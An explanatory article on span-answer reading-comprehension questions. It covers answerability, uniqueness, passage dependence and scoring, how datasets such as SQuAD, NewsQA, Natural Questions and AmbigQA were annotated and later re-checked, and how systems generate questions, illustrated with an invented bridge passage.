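# Generating Reading-Comprehension Questions with Span Answers: Answerability, Uniqueness and Questions That Need No Reading

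## What a span-answer question is and what makes one good

A span-answer question is a question about a text, called the passage, whose answer is one unbroken stretch of the passage's own words, called a span. The passage is usually a single paragraph. Answering such questions is called extractive question answering, because the answerer copies the answer from the passage. Developers train question-answering systems on large sets of these questions, and use other sets, held back from training, to measure how well a system reads. The best-known set is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues presented in *SQuAD* (2016).

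Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster (2021), in *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, sorted 60 datasets by the form of the answer: a word that fills a gap, a choice from a list, a yes or no, a span, or free text in the answerer's own words. A span question falls between two older exam formats, multiple choice and free answer, because the answerer gets no list of options but must take the answer from the words of the passage.

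### Passage, span and gold answer

A short invented passage will serve for all the examples:

> The Harrow Bridge opened in 1871. It was designed by Anna Teller. It replaced a wooden bridge, built in 1790, which a flood destroyed in 1868. The stone came from the Lune quarry and the oak from two nearby estates.

The answer to the question "Who designed the Harrow Bridge?" is the span "Anna Teller". A dataset stores this span with the question as the gold answer, which graders treat as correct. *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019), a survey of the field, defines the task formally. The passage is a sequence of n words, t₁ to tₙ, and the answer is a continuous run of words from tᵢ to tᵢ₊ₖ within the passage. The Harrow Bridge passage has 40 words. "Anna" is the eleventh and "Teller" the twelfth, so i is 11 and k is 1. A passage of n words contains n(n+1)/2 spans, which makes 820 here.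 An ordinary multiple-choice item has four options, so a random guess is far less likely to be right here and almost never is.

The main attraction of the format is that answers are easy to grade. If people explain in free text why the town needed a new bridge, one may write "the old one washed away" and another "because of what happened in 1868", and a grader has to decide whether these mean the same thing. Span answers all draw on the words of the passage, so a program can compare them with the gold answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues named this as an important benefit of the format. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (2019), which describes a reading-comprehension competition, converted every dataset it used to span answers, partly because their scores are more stable than scores for free text. The format is less realistic, though, because real questions often call for an answer that combines several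 parts of a text, which no single span can do.

### Scoring an answer

Graders use two measures, exact match (EM) and F1. Both begin by normalising the answer and the gold answer, which means stripping away differences that should not count. The official SQuAD scoring script, in the copy on the site of the AI company Hugging Face, turns capitals into lower case, removes punctuation, deletes the words "a", "an" and "the", and closes up extra spaces. Exact match is then 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

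- precision P = shared words ÷ words in the answer
- recall R = shared words ÷ words in the gold answer
- F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R), or 0 if the two share no words

Suppose the question is "What destroyed the wooden bridge?", the gold answer is "flood", and a language model replies "a flood in 1868". The reply is not a span of the passage, which reads "a flood destroyed in 1868", but a model that writes its own text can easily produce it. Normalisation deletes "a" and leaves three words, one of which is in the gold answer. Precision is 1/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is (2 × 1/3 × 1) ÷ (4/3) = 0.5. Exact match is 0. Few teachers would take marks off for that reply, and mismatches like it are among the reasons Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, doubt both measures.

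Many datasets reduce the problem by recording several gold answers. For "Where did the stone come from?", one annotator might highlight "Lune" and another "the Lune quarry". The answer "Lune quarry" scores an F1 of 2/3 and an exact match of 0 against the first, but 1 on both against the second. The script keeps the best score on each measure, so the answer gets full marks. It then averages these scores over all the questions and multiplies by 100.

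Even careful readers do not score 100. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against other people's on the SQuAD test questions, exact match was 77.0 and F1 was 86.8. Most of the mismatches were about where a span should begin or end. One reader chose "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough", a pair that scores 0 on exact match and 2/3 on F1. So F1 is mainly a way to give partial credit when readers disagree about a span's boundaries. *BOS Summary* (2026) still gives the same formulas for scoring language models on QuAC, a dataset of questions asked during a dialogue.

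### Answerability, uniqueness and the span

This kind of scoring is meaningful only if a question meets three criteria. The question must be answerable, meaning that the passage contains enough information to answer it. It must be unique, meaning that the passage supports only one answer. The answer must also be a span of the passage. A question can fail any one of these criteria while meeting, or nearly meeting, the other two, as the Harrow Bridge passage shows.

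| Question | What the passage offers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed the Harrow Bridge? | "Anna Teller" | meets all three criteria |
| Who designed the wooden bridge? | nothing, though "Anna Teller" is tempting | not answerable |
| When was the bridge built? | "1790" or "1871" | not unique |
| Where did the materials come from? | "the Lune quarry" and "two nearby estates" | two separate spans |
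| How many years lay between the flood and the opening? | three, by subtraction | not a span |
| What destroyed the wooden bridge? | "flood" | meets all three, but guessable |

The second question in the table can mislead a system because the passage contains a name of the right type. Anna Teller designed a bridge, so a system that looks for a person near the words "designed" and "bridge" will return her. For the second version of SQuAD, described in *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to write over 50,000 questions that the paragraph could not answer. Each paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. They reasoned that if every question has an answer, a system can succeed by choosing the span that seems most related to the question, without checking that the text supports it. For both people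 and machines, about half of all wrong answers to these questions were exactly the plausible span. On an unanswerable question, the answerer scores 1 on both EM and F1 for declining to answer and 0 for anything else.

"When was the bridge built?" has a different defect, because the passage mentions two bridges. A reader who takes "the bridge" to mean the subject of the passage will say 1871, while one who looks for the word "built" will say 1790. Even 1871 is questionable, since the passage gives the year the Harrow Bridge opened but not when it was built. SQuAD contains similar cases, including a question that asks for *the* main goal of criminal punishment when the passage describes only *a* major goal. Uniqueness applies to the meaning of the answer rather than the exact span, so a question that allows both "Lune" and "the Lune quarry" is still unique.

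Published definitions often combine answerability and uniqueness. *YourBench* (2025), a tool that generates test questions from a user's own documents, had annotators judge whether the supplied text alone gives a definite answer. In *QGEval*, a benchmark for judging generated questions, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2024) call a question answerable if a reader can answer it "distinctly" from the passage, which also implies uniqueness. It is better to keep the two criteria separate because the remedies differ. Adding the word "wooden" gives the question about when the bridge was built a single answer, but "Who designed the wooden bridge?" is unanswerable from the passage and can't be fixed without changing what it asks.

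*QGEval* also rates answer consistency, which is whether the answer supplied with the question really answers it. "When did the Harrow Bridge open?" is a good question, but a dataset that stores it with the wrong gold answer, "1868", will mark correct answers wrong. *ErrEval*, a later paper by the same group (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), has a label for each of these failures. "Information not mentioned" covers the question about the wooden bridge's designer, "vague" covers the one about the building date, and "off target answer" covers the wrong gold answer.

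The remaining two failures come from the format. Readers would agree on a complete answer to "Where did the materials come from?", but its two halves lie apart in the passage. The shortest single span that covers both is "the Lune quarry and the oak from two nearby estates", which also includes the words about the oak. Segal, Efrat and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple and Effective Model for Answering Multi-span Questions*, pointed out that a system limited to one span cannot answer such questions, and built a system that marks each word of the passage as inside or outside the answer. Sometimes the problem depends only on how the passage is worded. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Answers Should I Give?*, give the example of a question about Canada's official languages. The passage contains the phrase "English and French", which an annotator could highlight as one span. They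 prefer two, because a single span hides how many answers the question requires. The same choice would arise if the Harrow Bridge passage said that the materials came "from the Lune quarry and two nearby estates".

The gap between flood and opening is three years, but the word "three" does not appear in the passage. The question is still a sound test of reading, and may be a better one than most, since the reader must find two dates and subtract. DROP, a dataset of questions that call for arithmetic and comparison, has to allow numbers as answers for this reason. The span rule excludes some good questions along with the ungradable ones.

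### Answerable from the passage, or only with it

The last question in the table meets all three criteria, but its answer might be guessed without the passage. If asked what destroyed an old wooden bridge, someone who has never seen the passage will think of floods, fire, ice and perhaps war, and has a fair chance of naming the gold answer. The same person would have no basis for guessing the answer to "Who designed the Harrow Bridge?" Only the second question requires the passage, and none of the three criteria guarantees that property.

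Säuberli and Clematide (2024), in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, measured this distinction for multiple-choice questions. People or models first answer without the text, which gives a guessability score, and then with it, which gives an answerability score. The researchers call the difference text informativity. If four people in ten guess "flood" without the passage and all ten answer correctly with it, the question scores 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, while the question about the designer scores close to 1. Asking people to rate a question's quality does not replace this measurement. The study's six annotators also rated each question from 1 to 5, under instructions that mentioned the need to read the text. Their ratings rose with answerability but showed no clear relation to guessability.

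The same subtraction matters when we test a model. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with the text. Without it, one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50. The text therefore added 0.50 to the first score and only 0.10 to the second, a difference that the 0.60 scores alone don't show.

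A person or model can answer a question correctly without the passage in at least three ways. They can make an educated guess. They can recall facts learned at school or in training, so a question about who designed a famous real bridge may not require the passage. They can also use the other questions in the set. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave students questions like those on the SAT, the American college admissions test, with the passages removed, and asked how they had answered them. The strategies the students cited most were checking an answer for consistency with the other questions and reconstructing the missing passage's theme from the whole set. For example, if a set on the Harrow Bridge included "In what year did a flood destroy the wooden bridge?", it would give away the answer to "What destroyed the wooden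 bridge?"

Answerability, uniqueness and the span rule depend only on the question and the passage, but whether a question needs its passage also depends on the answerer and can change with time. Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *NeoQA*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on weekly news quizzes without any articles and found it more accurate on the older ones, whose events had reached its training data. A later model may therefore not need the article to answer a news question that an earlier model could not answer without it. To address this, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, excluded from their experiments the questions that a model answered correctly from the question alone.

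Invented passages prevent a model from answering from memory, which is one way to answer without reading. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) recommends replacing real names with made-up ones, so that "Bigos is a stew" becomes "Zorg is a stew" and the model's memory can neither supply the answer nor contradict it. The Harrow Bridge is invented, so no model has learned who designed it. But a model can still guess that a flood destroyed it, because floods are a common cause of bridge collapse. Glockner and colleagues, whose benchmark consists wholly of fictional news, still found models guessing when the articles lacked the information they needed.

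### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers have checked for these properties in several ways, none of which covers them all. The most direct is to reread annotators' work. A second reader who has read the passage can find unanswerable questions, ambiguous questions and wrong gold answers, but will have trouble noticing when a question could have been guessed without it. Ratings of generated questions, by people or by an LLM judge (a large language model used as a grader), have the same problem.

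Training experiments measure the quality of generated questions indirectly. Researchers train a question-answering system on the generated questions and test it on human-written ones. A gain shows that the generated set was useful as a whole, but any given question may still be unsound, since a system can learn from a set with many flawed questions.

Testing directly whether a question needs its passage requires removing or altering text. If a model answers correctly without the passage, it didn't need the passage, but it may still use the passage when it has one. A closer test of whether it does is to change a fact in the passage, such as moving the bridge's opening to 1874, and see whether the model's answer changes to match.

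Records of how people use the datasets show which questions, scoring rules and instructions produced a published score. Comparing generated tests with human-written ones shows whether both rank models in the same order. Two tests can produce the same ranking and still share a flaw, such as rewarding memorised knowledge.

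## How annotators write the questions, and what re-checks of their work found

Annotators' mistakes depend on how researchers set up the task. Annotators who read a paragraph before writing a question about it usually write one that the paragraph answers, but often in the paragraph's own words. If they have to ask before reading, their questions are more natural, but the text may not answer them.

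### Writing with the paragraph in view

SQuAD takes the first approach. Rajpurkar and colleagues ranked English Wikipedia articles with PageRank, which scores a page by the links that lead to it, and drew 536 at random from the top 10,000. They split these articles into paragraphs and removed images, tables and paragraphs shorter than 500 characters, which left 23,215 paragraphs.

Crowdworkers then wrote the questions. To qualify, a worker needed to have completed at least 1,000 tasks with an acceptance rate of 97%. The worker read a paragraph, typed up to five questions about it and, for each one, highlighted the smallest segment of the paragraph that answered it. The researchers suggested four minutes per paragraph and paid $9 an hour. To get questions in the workers' own words, they put a reminder at the top of every paragraph and disabled copying and pasting from the text. The workers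 produced 107,785 questions with answers.

The researchers collected more answers only for the test questions and the development questions, which are used to tune and inspect systems before the final test. Together these cover a fifth of the articles. At least two more workers saw each question with its paragraph and highlighted the shortest span that answered it, or left the answer blank if no span did. For 2.6% of the questions, at least one of these workers found no answer. The true share could be higher or lower, because the suggested pace was five questions in two minutes, and a worker in a hurry may give up on an answerable question or highlight something plausible for an unanswerable one. The training questions, about four in five of the total, have only the answer that their writer chose. Systems learn from these questions, including systems that generate questions.

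Slower checks found more faults. Rajpurkar's team went through 192 development questions, four from each article, and labelled 6.1% ambiguous, meaning that they disagreed with the worker's answer or that the question had no unique answer. That is only about 12 questions, too few to estimate the rate precisely, but *NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar rate from a larger check. Of 1,000 SQuAD questions labelled by hand, 5.4% had no answer, or no unique answer, in the text. *KorQuAD1.0* (Lim, Kim and Lee, 2019) followed SQuAD's procedure to collect 70,079 questions in Korean. Of 280 checked, 2.9% either relied on knowledge from outside the paragraph or had a wrongly highlighted answer. The teams counted slightly different things, so the lower Korean figure doesn't show that the Korean questions are better. But in all three checks the rate of faulty questions was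 somewhere around one in twenty, which is low for work done at this speed and price.

Another weakness of the design is that writers reuse the paragraph's words, and disabling copy and paste does not stop them from retyping a phrase. Trischler and colleagues measured the effect with a method that requires no understanding of the text. It scores each sentence by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight, and picks the highest-scoring sentence. On SQuAD's development questions, it picked the sentence that held the answer 79.4% of the time. On the Harrow Bridge passage, it would succeed with "What destroyed the wooden bridge?" because the right sentence contains "destroyed", "wooden" and "bridge". It would fail with "Who designed the Harrow Bridge?" because the sentence about Anna Teller shares only "designed" with the question, while the opening sentence contains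 "Harrow Bridge".

### Writing without seeing the passage

NewsQA was an attempt to avoid this overlap. It contains 119,633 questions about 12,744 CNN articles, and three separate groups of crowdworkers built it. The first group saw only an article's headline and summary points, and each worker wrote up to three questions about what the article might say. The researchers rejected questions that shared many words with the summary. The second group read the full article and highlighted an answer, marked the question as having no answer there, or rejected it as nonsensical. Each question went to 2.73 of these workers on average. For 43.2% of the questions, no two of them agreed, so a third group chose the best of the proposed answers or rejected them all.

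The word-matching method found the right sentence for only 35.4% of NewsQA questions. Part of the drop comes from length, since a news article has many more sentences than a paragraph. To measure the effect of length, Trischler and colleagues joined neighbouring SQuAD paragraphs into texts as long as the news articles and longer. Accuracy fell but stayed well above the NewsQA figure. They also judged that 33.9% of NewsQA questions required inference or combining several sentences, compared with 20.5% in SQuAD. Hiding the article from the question writers seems to produce questions that require more reading.

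One drawback is that the article may not answer the question. Workers agreed that the article held no answer for 9.5% of the questions, and they never reached agreement on another 4.5%. In 2018, Rajpurkar and colleagues found that the article did answer some of the NewsQA questions marked as having no answer, and that others asked for a summary. Trischler checked 1,000 NewsQA questions by hand and classed 6.4% as ambiguous or insufficient. One of them asks whose mother is moving to the White House. The article says that Barack Obama's mother-in-law is moving in, but never mentions Michelle Obama.

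In 2019 Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues at Google built *Natural Questions* from search queries instead of questions written for a dataset. They took queries of eight or more words that several people had typed into Google within a short period, and filtered out most that were not questions. They kept a query only if a Wikipedia page appeared among the top five results. About 50 annotators then worked through the pairs of query and page, spending an average of 80 seconds on each.

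The annotator first judged the query without seeing the page, and rejected it if it was ambiguous, incomprehensible, a matter of opinion or clearly built on a false assumption. Otherwise the annotator opened the page and selected a "long answer", the earliest paragraph, table or list that contained enough information to answer the question. Within it, the annotator marked a "short answer", which could be one span, several spans, or a yes or no. Only 49% of the queries received a long answer, and 36% a short one. The other 51% include queries that annotators rejected and queries that the page does not answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept these queries because they regard deciding whether to answer as part of the task.

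To check the answers, four experts, who had also prepared the annotators' guidelines, judged a sample of 139 long answers and then a sample of short ones. They labeled each answer correct, wrong, or "correct (but debatable)", meaning that it would satisfy one reasonable person and leave another with doubts. They reported that 90% of long answers and 84% of short answers were right, including the debatable ones. Only 59% of the long answers and 51% of the short ones were correct beyond reasonable doubt. When a page was not written to answer a user's query, a large share of the matches are partial, and whether to count those as errors is a choice.

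Real queries also let a program answer some questions without reading the page. Popular queries lead to the same Wikipedia pages, so 79% of the pages in the Natural Questions development set also appear in the training set. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried a program that finds the most similar training question about the same page and copies its long answer. It scored an F1 of 32.4 on long answers, against 73.4 for a single human annotator. SQuAD's makers prevented this by keeping each article's questions together in one portion of the data.

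| | SQuAD 1.1 | NewsQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the question's writer saw | the paragraph | headline and summary | no text |
| Word matching finds the answer's sentence | 79.4% | 35.4% | – |
| Questions with no recorded answer | none intended | 9.5% | 51% |
| One reader's F1 against other readers | 80.7 | 69.4 | 57.5 (short answers) |

The last row roughly shows how much the people answering the questions agree. Its first two figures come from one experiment, in which Trischler and colleagues had the same four English speakers answer 1,000 questions from each dataset. The Natural Questions figure is not strictly comparable, because it uses a different scoring rule that also penalises annotators for answering when most others would not. Still, as one would expect, agreement is lower where the question writers knew less about the text, since this leaves readers more room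 to differ about what counts as an answer.

### Questions that have no answer on purpose

NewsQA's question writers produced unanswerable questions by accident, and these made up only 9.5% of the questions, too few for anyone who wanted a large supply. For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues asked annotators to write unanswerable questions and set two requirements. Each question had to be relevant to the paragraph, since otherwise a system could spot the unanswerable ones by how few words they shared with the paragraph. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer. On the Harrow Bridge passage, "Who won the 1966 World Cup?" is irrelevant. "How much did the Harrow Bridge cost?" is relevant but has no plausible answer, because the passage mentions no sum of money. "Who designed the wooden bridge?" meets both requirements.

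Workers saw a whole article from the first SQuAD, paragraph by paragraph, along with the answerable questions that earlier workers had written, which served as models so that the new questions would look similar. For each paragraph, a worker wrote up to five questions that could not be answered from it, with a suggested time of seven minutes. The researchers dropped the questions of anyone who wrote 25 or fewer on an article, since those workers had often struggled with the task and given up. This left 53,775 new questions. One asks for the name of a 1937 treaty that the paragraph mentions but never names. The tempting wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which the paragraph dates to 1940.

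The researchers then read 100 of the new questions, chosen at random from the development set, and found that 93 were unanswerable. The paragraph did answer the other seven, so a system that answered them correctly would be marked wrong. A separate group of workers answered every question in the development and test sets, with answerable and unanswerable questions mixed together. Each question received 4.8 answers on average, and the majority answers scored an F1 of 89.5 on the test set. The best system the researchers tried in 2018 scored 66.3, though the same design had reached 85.8 on the first SQuAD. A program that declined every question would have scored 48.9.

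Unanswerable questions made by a program were much easier to detect than those written by people. One automatic method pairs a question with a different paragraph from the same article that shares some of the question's words. Another edits an answerable question by replacing a name or number with a similar one, or a word with its opposite. The 2018 system scored 83.0 on a test built with the first method and 89.6 on one built with the second, but 67.6 on the human-written questions in the development set. Each time, it had been trained on the same kind of questions it was tested on, so unfamiliarity does not explain the gap.

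Models have since passed all of these scores, and a later section covers how current ones handle unanswerable questions. Kwiatkowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that systems already outperformed people on both versions of SQuAD. They also objected that a question written to be unanswerable can be recognised as such with little reasoning. Their paper does not test this, but the hand check of 100 questions gives it some support. Of those, 21 swapped a name, number or date, 20 used an opposite, and 9 added or removed a negation. Half of the sample therefore came from three simple edits, and a system could learn to look for their traces. The other half is more varied and includes a question about who discovered the plague bacterium, written for a paragraph that names only the people who linked the bacterium to the Black Death.

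### Questions with several answers

Under SQuAD's instructions, workers highlight one segment per question, which hides a problem whenever the paragraph contains several correct answers. In the Korean dataset, for example, one question is which river rises on the Tibetan Plateau. The gold answer is the Huang He, but the passage also lists the Chang Jiang, the Indus, the Mekong and others. A reader who answered "Mekong" would score zero.

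Zhang and colleagues separate two terms that researchers often confuse. A multi-answer question needs several distinct things for a complete answer, while "multi-span" describes only how an annotator recorded the answer, as several highlighted stretches of text instead of one. The question about Canada's official languages is therefore multi-answer however an annotator highlights the answer. To study what determines the number of answers, Zhang and colleagues examined 6,857 questions from three datasets that allow several spans, and counted 5,460 with one answer and 1,397 with more than one. These datasets deliberately include multi-answer questions, so the proportion doesn't show how common such questions are elsewhere.

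Some questions specify the number of answers, as in "What are the two official languages of Puerto Rico?" Others leave the number to the passage, as in "Which countries does the Danube River flow through?", where the passage lists ten. In DROP and Quoref, whose crowdworkers had the passage in front of them, the question alone settled the number in just over 70% of cases. In MultiSpanQA, which takes its questions from the search queries of Natural Questions, the number depended on the passage in 75.9% of cases. People who write a question from a passage know how many answers it has and often reveal the number in the wording, while people searching for information rarely know it. The annotators found badly recorded answers in only 1.4% of questions.

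Some questions have several correct answers, such as which ten countries the Danube flows through. Others have several answers because the question has several meanings, and the asker wanted only one of the answers. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, looked for these ambiguous questions in a version of Natural Questions that keeps only the queries with a short answer and removes the Wikipedia page. Their workers searched Wikipedia freely, listed every plausible answer, and rewrote the question for each one so that it had only that answer. For the development and test questions, two workers did this independently and a third reviewed the results.

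More than half of those questions had more than one answer. In a sample of 100 questions, the most common source of ambiguity, at 39%, was an unclear reference to an event. For example, a query about when two characters in a television drama marry could mean their informal wedding or the legal one. Unclear names accounted for 23%, such as a query about the American footballer Clay Matthews that fits both a father and his son. The Natural Questions annotators were supposed to reject ambiguous queries at the first step, but they judged each query before seeing any page, and Min and colleagues report that many ambiguities appear only after some research. To see that "When did Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone come out?" is ambiguous, for example, one has to know that the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November.

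The figure of one half should not be applied to questions about a single passage, because AmbigQA counts every answer that Wikipedia supports, while uniqueness, as defined in the last section, concerns one passage. For example, a paragraph about the younger Clay Matthews makes clear which player the question means. Some ambiguities remain even within a passage, as on the Harry Potter page, which gives both dates in neighbouring sentences. The 5% to 6% found in hand checks of SQuAD is a better guide to how often annotators write ambiguous questions about a passage.

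Two re-checks published in 2026 also suggest that fewer than half of the search questions themselves are ambiguous. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, propose a stricter test that counts a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under one reading. By this test, "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta are the capitals of different Georgias, but "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct at once. They drew 2,000 AmbigQA questions and set aside 321 whose answers change over time. Of the remaining 1,679, they relabelled 206 from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 the other way. Their final counts imply that 605 of these questions were originally labelled ambiguous, so the re-check overturned about a third of those labels. They also corrected wrong or outdated answers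 for 73 questions and added missing answers for 56.

Most of the relabelling follows from the new definition, not from carelessness by the original workers. AmbigQA had asked for all distinct answers, so a worker who listed the peak, the state and the country where the oldest bristlecone pine grows was following the instructions. The distinction still matters to anyone who stores gold answers, because an ambiguous question needs rewording, whereas the pine question only needs a gold list that includes all three places.

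Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) found in *What Is a Clarification?* that some AmbigQA questions have only one answer as they stand, and that the extra answers come from rewrites that ask something else. "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" has one answer on any given day, but AmbigQA supplies three, for three different release dates. The instructions help explain this, since Min and colleagues told workers to replace a time-dependent question with versions for up to three recent events. In other cases a rewrite was still ambiguous, several rewrites led to the same answer, a valid reading was missing, or the answer was wrong. For example, AmbigQA dated the making of the first *Texas Chain Saw Massacre* to July 1974, and the corrected answer is July to August 1973.

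Tang and colleagues repaired 96 AmbigQA questions and added four of their own to make a cleaned set of 100. They picked the questions by hand, so the set cannot be used to estimate the error rate of AmbigQA as a whole. They also had models list every answer they could to each question, and compared the lists with the reference answers. With the researchers' own method for producing the lists, GPT-5.4-mini scored an F1 of 74.1 on the cleaned set and 46.6 on 1,000 ordinary AmbigQA questions. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to annotation errors, though the hand-picked questions may also be easier.

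The two re-checks would sometimes disagree. Tang and colleagues keep "Who made the song 'Total Eclipse of the Heart'?" as ambiguous, with two possible answers: Jim Steinman, who wrote and produced it, and Bonnie Tyler, the singer who first recorded it. Lee and colleagues merge answers that describe different sides of the same thing, such as a band and its vocalist, if one reply can include both without being misleading. By that rule, a reply that names both Steinman and Tyler seems to be a single complete answer.

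### What agreement between annotators can prove

Researchers often cite agreement between annotators as evidence that their questions are sound, but the figure depends heavily on how they measure it. On the test questions of the page-free version of Natural Questions, Min and colleagues found that two annotators gave the same answer only 49.2% of the time when a program compared the exact text. Much of that disagreement comes from ambiguous questions, but some of it is only wording. Kwiatkowski and colleagues asked 25 annotators where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle. They got 11 different answers, all correct, from "lungs" to a long phrase about the semilunar valve and the pulmonary arteries, while five annotators decided the page had no adequate short answer. The question is sound despite this variation, so low agreement on the exact span is weak evidence against a question.

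Estimates of human performance vary even for one dataset. Rajpurkar's team reported an F1 of 90.5 on the SQuAD development set. Trischler's team had four readers answer 1,000 questions from the same set, scored them against answers from a different set of workers, and got 80.7. Scores also depend on the type of answer. In the original SQuAD test, readers scored 95.4 when the answer was a person's name and 82.4 when it was a verb phrase, whose boundaries are less clear. A dataset with mostly names as answers will therefore show higher agreement than one with mostly explanations, whatever the quality of its questions.

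Agreement among annotators is better evidence that a question has an answer at all. In the Natural Questions sample, when at least 40% of the 25 annotators found a long answer on the page, the experts judged 114 of 122 answers correct or debatable. When fewer did, more than a third of the answers were wrong. One annotator's decision about whether a page answers a query is unreliable, but combining several decisions is much more reliable. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' scoring therefore requires a system to answer only if at least two of five annotators did.

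Some agreement, however, comes from the procedure. In NewsQA, at least two workers agreed on 56.8% of the questions before the third group picked from a short list of answers, and on 95.5% afterwards, counting agreement that there was no answer. It is far easier to match someone exactly when picking from a short list than when highlighting words in a full article. The validated answers do seem sound, since human readers' F1 scores on the questions that needed validation and those that did not were within 1.4 points of each other. Instructions to choose the shortest span or the earliest paragraph also raise agreement, because they lead annotators to the same place even when another answer further down would serve equally well.

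Agreement on one answer does not show that the answer is unique, because two readers may settle on the same reading of "the bridge" without noticing another. In AmbigQA, a single worker per question found several answers for 47% of the training questions, while two workers and a reviewer found them for 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions. Harder questions explain some of the test set's higher figure, but Min and colleagues attribute the lower training figure to the use of one worker. The answer lists of two independent workers matched with an F1 of only 60.8. Lists that failed review either missed an answer that the other worker had found or included an invalid one.

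High agreement can also just mean that people are applying the same rule. Min and colleagues compared their own answers with the reviewers' on 50 questions and reached an F1 of 89.0. Two members of Lee's team labelled 150 questions, some of them from AmbigQA, and gave the same label to 88%. Yet the two teams disagree about roughly a third of the questions that Min's team called ambiguous.

A system trained on annotators' choices can also learn the rule they follow. Trischler and colleagues noticed that one of their models beat human readers on SQuAD questions that were ambiguous or lacked enough information. The most likely explanation is that the model had learned which span SQuAD's workers tend to highlight in such cases, which a new reader would not know.

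## How systems generate questions from a passage

SQuAD's crowdworkers typed a question and then highlighted its answer. A program can work in the same order, pick an answer first and write a question to fit it, or generate both as a single text. The choice affects which of the three criteria the questions are likely to fail, whether the program uses hand-written grammar rules or a large language model.

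### Which comes first, the question or the answer

A generator has to produce a question q and an answer a from a passage c. The probability that it produces a particular pair is P(q, a | c), read as "the probability of q and a, given c". There are two ways to split this probability into steps:

- answer first: P(q, a | c) = P(a | c) × P(q | a, c)
- question first: P(q, a | c) = P(q | c) × P(a | q, c)

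On the Harrow Bridge passage, an answer-first system might pick "Anna Teller" with a probability of 0.1 and then, given that answer, write "Who designed the Harrow Bridge?" with a probability of 0.3, so the pair has a probability of 0.03. A perfect model would give the pair the same probability whether it generated the answer or the question first. Real systems only approximate these probabilities, and their mistakes depend on the information available at each step.

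An answer-first system that selects word positions in the passage always meets the span rule, but the question it then writes may not fit the answer, or may fit other answers too. Starting from "1790", for example, it could write "When was the bridge built?", which does not have a unique answer. The system must also choose which of the passage's 820 spans to ask about before writing any questions, and it may select a badly cut span, such as "Lune quarry and".

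A question-first system can find the boundaries of an answer more easily, because "Where did the stone come from?" makes it clear that the answer stops at "quarry". But a question it writes may have no answer in the passage. If the system writes "Who designed the wooden bridge?" and its answering step must always return a span, it will probably return "Anna Teller", and the dataset will contain an unanswerable question with a wrong gold answer.

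A system that produces the question and answer together writes one text, such as "question: Who designed the Harrow Bridge? answer: Anna Teller", and so models P(q, a | c) directly. The order still matters because a language model generates each word based on the words before it, so whichever part comes first shapes the other. For this reason, Shakeri, dos Santos and colleagues (2020) built both question-first and answer-first systems in *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems*. These systems write the answer out instead of pointing to it, so the answer may not occur in the passage, and the researchers had to discard 10% to 15% of the generated pairs for that reason.

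### Turning statements into questions by rule

Before large question sets existed, researchers wrote rules by hand. Heilman and Smith (2010), in *Good Question! Statistical Ranking for Question Generation*, described a system that turns each statement in a text into many questions and then ranks them. The passage's third sentence reads "It replaced a wooden bridge, built in 1790, which a flood destroyed in 1868." Their method would handle it roughly as follows:

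1. Simplify the sentence by turning one of its clauses into a statement: "A flood destroyed a wooden bridge in 1868."
2. Choose an answer phrase, here "in 1868", and remove it. A program that recognises names and dates labels the phrase as a date, so the question word is "when".
3. Split the main verb: "A flood did destroy a wooden bridge."
4. Swap the subject and the auxiliary verb: "did a flood destroy a wooden bridge".
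5. Put the question word in front: "When did a flood destroy a wooden bridge?"

Choosing other answer phrases from the same statement produces "What destroyed a wooden bridge in 1868?" and "What did a flood destroy in 1868?" Eight hand-written patterns mark phrases that English grammar does not allow to be moved to the front of a question. Without these patterns, the rules could produce ungrammatical questions such as "What did it replace a wooden bridge which destroyed?"

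Student raters judged 428 generated questions, and a majority found no fault in only 27.3% of them. To pick out the better questions, Heilman and Smith trained a statistical ranker on 2,807 other rated questions, using features such as length, grammar and the number of vague nouns and pronouns. Of the questions ranked in the top fifth, 52.3% were acceptable.

The faults are those one would expect of an answer-first method. Only 1.4% of the questions had no answer in the article, since each was made from a statement in it. But 19.6% were too vague to understand, which is close to a failure of uniqueness. For example, the rules turn "It was designed by Anna Teller" into "Who was it designed by?" Ranking cut the vague share to 7.0%. The raters marked only 0.9% as having an answer that was obvious without the article, but they had just read the article.

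### Neural networks trained on SQuAD

SQuAD provided enough examples for a neural network to learn to write questions without hand-written rules. Du, Shao and Cardie (2017), in *Learning to Ask*, trained one on 70,484 pairs of a sentence and a question that a crowdworker asked about it. The network encodes the sentence and then writes the question word by word. It receives no answer and produces none, so it covers only the first step of the question-first order, P(q | c).

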